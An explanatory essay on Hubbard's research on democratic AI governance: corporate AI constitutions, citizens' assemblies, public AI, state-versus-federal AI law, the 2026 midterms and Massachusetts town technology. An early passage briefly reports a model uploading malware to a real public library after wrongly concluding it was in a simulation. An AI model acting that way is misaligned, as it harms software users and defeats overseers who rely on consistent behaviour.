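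Companies currently make most of these decisions, and some have begun to publish them. *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Larkin, 2026) describes the 84-page constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and the code of conduct that Microsoft published in September. Under both, models must not deceive users or help with crimes. The companies differ on whether AI could have interests of its own. Microsoft rejects the idea of AI welfare, while Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status.

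A published constitution addresses part of Hubbard's complaint about hidden values because outsiders can read what the company intends, but it can't guarantee that the model will behave that way. Larkin reports that Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was working in a simulation. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, acknowledged that Claude doesn't always follow the constitution. Tests like the one in *Crocodile Tears* are useful because they examine a model's choices as well as its stated values.

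The case for letting companies decide is that they know their models best and can correct them quickly, and that customers who dislike a model's values can choose another. But switching doesn't help much if competing models have similar values. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, but consultation doesn't in itself give reviewers a vote.

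Experts and regulators could decide instead. They don't depend on sales, and they can examine a model in ways most users can't. The Roadmap's licences and audits follow this approach, and a badging scheme probably would too. But technical knowledge doesn't settle questions of value, so an engineer who can measure how often a model puts factory safety above clean rivers has no special authority to say how often it should.

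Hubbard wants the public to help decide what values AI systems follow. In her essay *Cooperative Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence*, she calls for people to "collectively and cooperatively govern the AI systems that are impacting their lives". She describes citizens' assemblies, including one in Belgium in which 60 randomly selected people discussed AI to inform European policy. She also points to the Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies, which collect public views on how AI should behave. Both of the project's co-founders are former members of her research network.

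Some of her proposals give people economic power. In a data cooperative, members pool their personal data, decide who may use it and share any income. AI companies need good data, so a large cooperative could bargain with them over how they use its members' data. But people can also participate in AI development without gaining economic power. In one of her examples, thousands of people contributed language data to Aya, a project run by the AI company Cohere. Anyone can download the resulting model, but the contributors have no financial stake in it.

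Hubbard calls Anthropic's independent trustees and Meta's Oversight Board steps in the right direction, but wants users to have decision-making power as well. Some evidence supports her scepticism about voluntary promises. In 2019, the Business Roundtable, an American business group, published a pledge by companies to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Researchers later found no material change in how the companies treated these groups.

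In the Q&A, Hubbard says the public already has some power through regulation, lawsuits and "demanding better". She therefore sees regulators as one way for the public to exercise control, and objects instead to leaving the discussion to a handful of companies.

### How democratic is the Roadmap?

In her essay, Hubbard says public participation should come with "actual power, enforceable oversight, and an economic stake". The Roadmap, which she co-wrote earlier, doesn't fully meet this standard.

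Under the Roadmap, citizens have power mainly as voters, who elect the politicians overseeing the agencies. They can also go to court when an AI system violates existing protections, but they have no direct vote on what a licensed model may do. A company could turn down the incentives that Allen and colleagues propose for public input, or take the money and still make the final decision itself. The Roadmap's ideas for citizens' assemblies and public seats on company boards are less developed than its proposals for agencies.

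"Democratic" is still a fair label in the ordinary sense, since elected governments would control the regulators. Most people would call food safety or aviation rules democratic, though they never vote on them directly. But a vote every few years gives people very little influence over a chatbot's values, which falls short of the Roadmap's own idea of autonomy.

### Objections to public control

AI companies can release several models in the time it takes to organise a citizens' assembly. Hubbard responds that rapid development makes experiments with public control more urgent. That is a reason to start early, but it doesn't make assemblies faster. A better answer is to have the public set broad priorities, which change slowly, and let specialists apply them to each new model. For instance, an assembly could decide that chatbots should present both sides of a tragic choice, without reviewing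 every update.

This division of labour would also help answer the objection that most people don't understand the technology. The technical staff whom the Roadmap wants governments to hire could explain the options and check whether companies had followed the public's decisions. The staff would still have a lot of influence, because how they describe the options can affect what people choose.

Majorities might also impose their values on minorities. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who has written with Hubbard, addressed this in an essay with Nathan Sanders and Norman Eisen. The Berkman Klein Center's *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024) quotes their view that AI can't please everybody but can "protect minority rights under majority rule". That describes a goal without a method for reaching it. *Crocodile Tears* more practically suggests that a model ask about the user's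 values before it answers. This would suit a question about someone's career, but not software that decides who gets a loan, where one rule has to apply to everyone. In such cases, minorities would need legal rights that a majority couldn't vote away.

Companies could also capture the public bodies that are supposed to control them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *How to build AI for democracy*, acknowledge that public institutions can become corrupt but argue that voters can at least remove the people in charge. Their argument is weaker when officials keep the rules secret, as with the unpublished federal framework for frontier models.

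### The case for public AI

Public AI would let governments influence the technology by building some of it themselves. *Policy 101*, the lab's primer on the subject by Schneier, Hubbard and Saddat Nazir, defines public AI as public ownership of some of the things AI depends on, such as computing power, data and models, together with regulation of private AI companies as if they were public utilities.

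They argue that a few companies control the most advanced models even though decades of publicly funded research made those models possible. They cite NASA and ARPANET, the military research network that led to the internet, as precedents for public investment. Like the Roadmap, they want governments to depend less on private companies, and they add that public systems would support research that the market neglects. They recommend building public alternatives under democratic oversight and hiring experts to run them.

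Cloud computing is especially concentrated. Hubbard writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the market. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had to make deals with large cloud providers to get enough computing power, often in exchange for shares. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier compares a public option to public roads and the postal service, and says it should counterbalance corporate AI rather than replace it. For example, if a public chatbot explained how it weighed competing values, users might start to expect the same from private ones.

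Someone would still need to choose a public model's values, and a government could use the model to promote its own views. The primer proposes political oversight and public participation, so public AI depends on solving the problems of democratic control described above. Private alternatives would provide some protection, which is a good reason to prefer public AI as a counterbalance to private AI rather than a state monopoly.

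The main objection is cost. Hubbard acknowledges that alternatives to the corporate clouds need a great deal of capital, and that the existing cooperative ones can't support training large AI systems. A white paper presented by the German project reframe[Tech] calls for at least one fully open-source model that can match the best private ones. Governments would have to keep paying to match private models as they improved, and few people would use a public chatbot that was much worse.

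A smaller programme would still be worthwhile. Public computers could let independent researchers repeat experiments like *Crocodile Tears* on new models, with many more dilemmas and the options in random order. This would cost far less than building a competitor to Claude or GPT. It would also show the public how the models they already use rank competing values, though the companies would still decide whether to change those models.

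## What does her work say about states, elections and local government?

A government would have to set up most of the public control Hubbard wants, and American politicians disagree about whether the federal government or the states should govern AI. Hubbard doesn't appear to have published a signed analysis of state AI bills or of AI in elections, and her colleagues have done most of her lab's work on elections. Her recent research is about local government, especially how Massachusetts towns use technology to hear from residents.

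### Washington against the states

States have been far more active than Congress. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues counted 345 technology laws that 48 states passed in 2025 (*State Technology Policy Report 2025*). Congress still had no comprehensive framework for AI in April 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026).

The dispute is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. In 2025, a provision in President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have stopped states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it on 1 July (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), by a vote of 99 to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise but then turned against it. She objected that it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives"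 before Congress passed its own protections, as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to override them. In March 2026, the White House published a non-binding framework that recommended preemption. An unsigned tracker, *AI State Legislation*, reports that Blackburn had just released a draft bill to write the December order into law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would also set national rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argues that preemption will require this kind of bipartisan compromise. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027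 will lapse with the current Congress.

The argument for a single national rule starts with the cost of complying with different state rules. A company with ten employees that sells hiring software in every state might need a yearly bias audit in one state, a notice to each applicant in another, and a human to hear appeals in a third. It could do all three, but it would also have to track fifty legislatures, which would take a much larger share of its income than of Microsoft's. If two states made contradictory demands, it would need two products. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) argues that a moratorium would keep the rules consistent while Congress worked on a full framework.

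Interstate commerce also creates a democratic problem. Companies that don't want to build a separate product for each state may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. California's legislators would then in effect set rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote them out.

Supporters of state action answer that waiting for Congress could mean having no rules at all. A state can try a law on a few million people, and other states can copy it or learn from its mistakes. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont, called the states "the laboratories of democracy" in a debate reported by Future Caucus, a network of young legislators. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* challenges the idea that state laws have little in common, finding that laws from 2023 to 2025 shared aims including transparency, safety and accountability. This weakens the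 claim that state laws are chaotic more than the complaint about cost, since two states can both want transparency and still require different paperwork.

The Federation of American Scientists considers states the quickest regulators but says they lack the AI expertise of federal agencies and large companies. The Roadmap had already called for building that expertise in state agencies.

Cost is a good reason for Congress to replace state rules with a federal one, but a much weaker reason for a moratorium, which could have blocked state rules for a decade even if Congress never wrote its own. Priestley prefers a federal minimum that states can add to. This would protect people everywhere and let states experiment, but companies would still face many of the costs they complain about.

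In *As the US Midterms Approach* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, two writers close to Hubbard's work, say the December order helped industry lobbyists and undermined people who had spent years pushing for state regulation. They cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

### The 2026 midterms

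After the November elections, the Ash Center published *What the 2026 Midterm Results Mean for Technology Policy*, an overview based on local ballot measures and the proposals of newly elected officials. The center's *News and Analysis* page lists no author for it, so it shouldn't be attributed to Hubbard.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, featured heavily in both kinds of evidence. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction. Arria (2026) reports in *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* that voters approved 40 of them. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher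 regulations ahead* (2026).

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes proposals from two winners in Texas. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a pause on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Other winners addressed AI itself. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, proposed a public "AI dividend" and a federal agency to regulate frontier models, similar to the regulator in the Roadmap. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) notes that Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, had co-sponsored the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024.

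These results don't show what the country as a whole thinks of AI. The measures were in places where opponents had already organised, and residents can reject a data centre because of its electricity use without having any view on how chatbots behave. Marwick also lists the cost of living, tariffs and Trump's unpopularity among the reasons for the Democratic sweep. Still, the measures gave residents a direct vote on part of the AI industry, which most of the consultations Hubbard has written about don't offer.

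### AI in campaigns and public comments

Hubbard's colleagues have written more directly about AI and elections. Hillary Lehr, a policy fellow, wrote the lab's October 2026 field report on how campaigns and voters were using AI in the midterms. Archon Fung, who directs the Ash Center, worked with Bailey Flanigan and others on a chapter about campaigns, election administration, social movements and citizen deliberation. According to the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI*, they argue that AI's effect on democracy will depend less on the technology than on how leaders and institutions use and regulate it. This fits the Roadmap's idea of interaction risks.

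In *Massachusetts Open Meeting Law Policy Brief*, Woodland, Ramamurthy and Hubbard (2026) warn that AI-generated messages could flood the public comments that officials receive before a decision. They cite a *Los Angeles Times* story from February 2026 about an AI-powered campaign that may have killed a key vote on air quality. They want Massachusetts to borrow from a Californian proposal and specify that the public's right to participate doesn't extend to AI systems.

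The rule would be harder to apply than it sounds, because a resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter still has an opinion. An official who receives 5,000 similar emails needs to know how many people are behind them, and checking for AI-written text won't show that. DAOs had the same difficulty counting people when members opened several wallets.

### How Massachusetts towns use digital tools

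Hubbard's largest contribution on state and local government is *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts* (Hubbard, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study on which she is the first of six authors. It examines the digital tools that help residents take part in government, help officials listen and decide, and deliver public services. The study builds on the Ash Center's *A Framework for Digital Civic Infrastructure*, which Hubbard wrote with Cynthia Garcia. The lab published the framework in October 2025.

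The six authors compare representative government to a spinal cord. Residents say what they want, officials turn it into decisions, and agencies and courts carry out and review them. If the connections fail, residents can be very active without having any effect.

They start with local government because people encounter it most often, though few take part in it. In 260 Massachusetts towns, any voter can attend the town meeting and vote on budgets and local laws. The study cites research on six towns where median attendance over twenty years was below 6 percent of registered voters. In New Bedford, turnout was 13 percent in the 2023 mayoral election and 49 percent in the presidential election a year later.

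Between May and October 2025, the researchers interviewed 32 municipal and state leaders and audited the websites, social media, meetings and local news for 58 of the state's 351 municipalities. The table gives some of the audit's results.

| What the researchers found | Share of municipalities |
|---|---|
| A community-run Facebook group | 100% |
| Online payments | 98% |
| An official Facebook page | 97% |
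| Recordings of meetings posted online | Over 86% |
| IT staff listed on the website | 78% |
| Meetings where remote participants can speak | Fewer than half |
| Public records requests by email only | 43% |
| An AI chatbot on the website | 5% (3 of 58) |

Towns have made it easier to pay bills than to see where the money goes. Municipalities shared over 83 percent of their budgets as PDFs, usually large spreadsheets that are hard to read. Nearly a quarter of the meeting minutes were in files that residents couldn't search.

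Austin Cyganiewicz, a town manager, used AI tools to build budget websites for Rutland and later Sutton because commercial products were too expensive. Rutland residents can now see five-year forecasts and compare their town's finances with those of its neighbours. The code is public, so other towns could adapt it. But they would need someone to maintain it, and small towns are the least likely to have technical staff.

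Most towns buy their software from a few companies. CivicPlus runs 85 percent of the websites in the audit, and Granicus runs another 10 percent. OpenGov supplies 57 percent of the systems for permits and licences. Officials described rising subscription fees and the high cost of moving their data elsewhere. Hubbard and colleagues recommend that the state require vendors to disclose who owns them and to let towns export their data in standard formats. Being able to move their records would give towns some bargaining power, even if they never build their own software. Hubbard raised the same concern about concentrated ownership in her Web3 research, but the remedy here is more practical.

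Towns can also bargain together. Eight municipalities in the North Shore IT Collaborative share cybersecurity and technical support. The chief information officer of Danvers, the town that leads the group, estimates that members have cut costs by about 25 percent compared with buying alone.

The weakest tools were those for making decisions. Officials had surveys, social media and many reports, but little to help them interpret it, and some used ChatGPT on their own initiative to summarise documents. Many surveys were one-offs, and officials admitted that they struggled to show residents what difference their answers had made. Cambridge does better by letting residents decide how to spend $1 million of the city's budget and then see the winning projects being built.

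Hubbard and colleagues chose the municipalities for variety rather than at random, and they interviewed volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in technology. The percentages therefore describe these 58 places, not the whole state. The researchers recorded whether a tool existed, not how many people used it. More technology may not mean more participation. They cite research in Michigan that linked better broadband to higher turnout among urban residents but lower turnout among rural ones.

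### Changing the Open Meeting Law

All 58 municipalities had a community Facebook group, but many officials stayed out of them because they feared breaking the state's Open Meeting Law. The law requires public bodies to announce meetings 48 hours ahead, keep minutes and let people watch. It also forbids a quorum of members, usually a majority, from discussing public business outside a meeting.

Suppose a town board has five members, so three make a quorum. One posts on Facebook that a proposed car park is a waste of money, a second comments in agreement, and a third posts separately that she will vote against it. None of them meant to hold a meeting, but together they may have revealed the board's decision before the public could speak. Even a "like" can cause a violation, according to a companion guide from the Ash Center.

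Hubbard wrote the policy brief on this problem with Kenneth Woodland, a municipal lawyer and former city councillor, and Rishab Ramamurthy, a law student. Their 17 recommendations include clearer guidance from the attorney general and protection for officials who post in good faith. They also recommend changing the definition of deliberation so that a post addressed to the general public doesn't count unless a fellow member replies.

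This would let officials answer residents without consulting a lawyer first, but it could also open a loophole. Separate posts that together convey a quorum's position can count as deliberation under the current interpretation. The proposed wording would let all three board members announce their votes in separate posts, as long as they didn't reply to one another. Residents who use Facebook would see the posts, but others would arrive at a meeting whose outcome was already settled. A narrower exception could protect factual answers and meeting information but not statements about how a member will vote.

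The brief also recommends that the legislature make remote and hybrid meetings permanent, fund the equipment and require that the public be able to comment as well as watch. Woodland and colleagues compare other states' rules. California requires larger cities and counties to let people comment remotely and to plan for technical failures, while Texas requires a quorum to be physically present in one place. Massachusetts can see how each rule works before choosing its own.

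Woodland and colleagues say in their brief that the temporary permission for remote meetings lasts until 30 June 2028, but the state's own page, *The Open Meeting Law*, gives 30 June 2027, so the legislature may have a year less than the brief suggests.

Some towns already use AI to transcribe meetings and draft minutes. A made-up sentence could put a false account of a decision on the record. The brief asks the attorney general's office to say whether AI-drafted minutes satisfy the law and how much human review they need.

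### Engaged California

California has gone further by creating Engaged California, a state programme in which people share their experiences online, discuss policy options and look for agreement. Hubbard's Massachusetts study cites it as an example of connecting public opinion to decisions, but she doesn't appear to have been involved in the programme or the law that now supports it.

The programme's first project followed the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Marino and Weinberg write in the Miami Herald that more than 900 people affected by the fires submitted over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options. They say the resulting plan is shaping decisions on burying power lines and on fire-resistant building standards. A second round was open to all 247,000 state employees and produced more than 2,600 ideas, mostly for making government faster and smarter, according to democracy.community's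 *Why Democracy Needs Bureaucracy*.

The law grew out of AB 2103. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the bill would make the programme permanent so that it could continue under later governors. The version that passed the State Assembly didn't define what counts as deliberation or which technology to use, according to democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California*. This lets the organisers improve their methods, but it could also let a less interested governor replace a real discussion with a short survey.

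Participants in the programme advise the government but have no binding vote, so it falls short of the "actual power" Hubbard called for in her essay on cooperatives. The programme can still influence policy if officials have to explain publicly why they accepted or rejected the participants' recommendations.

In May 2026, California opened a new round of public debate on how AI is affecting people's jobs and communities. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* describes a second stage, planned for later that year, in which a smaller representative group would discuss what the government should do. If Congress overrides state AI laws, California could still act on some of the participants' ideas, such as retraining workers, but it might no longer be able to regulate the AI systems that affect their jobs.
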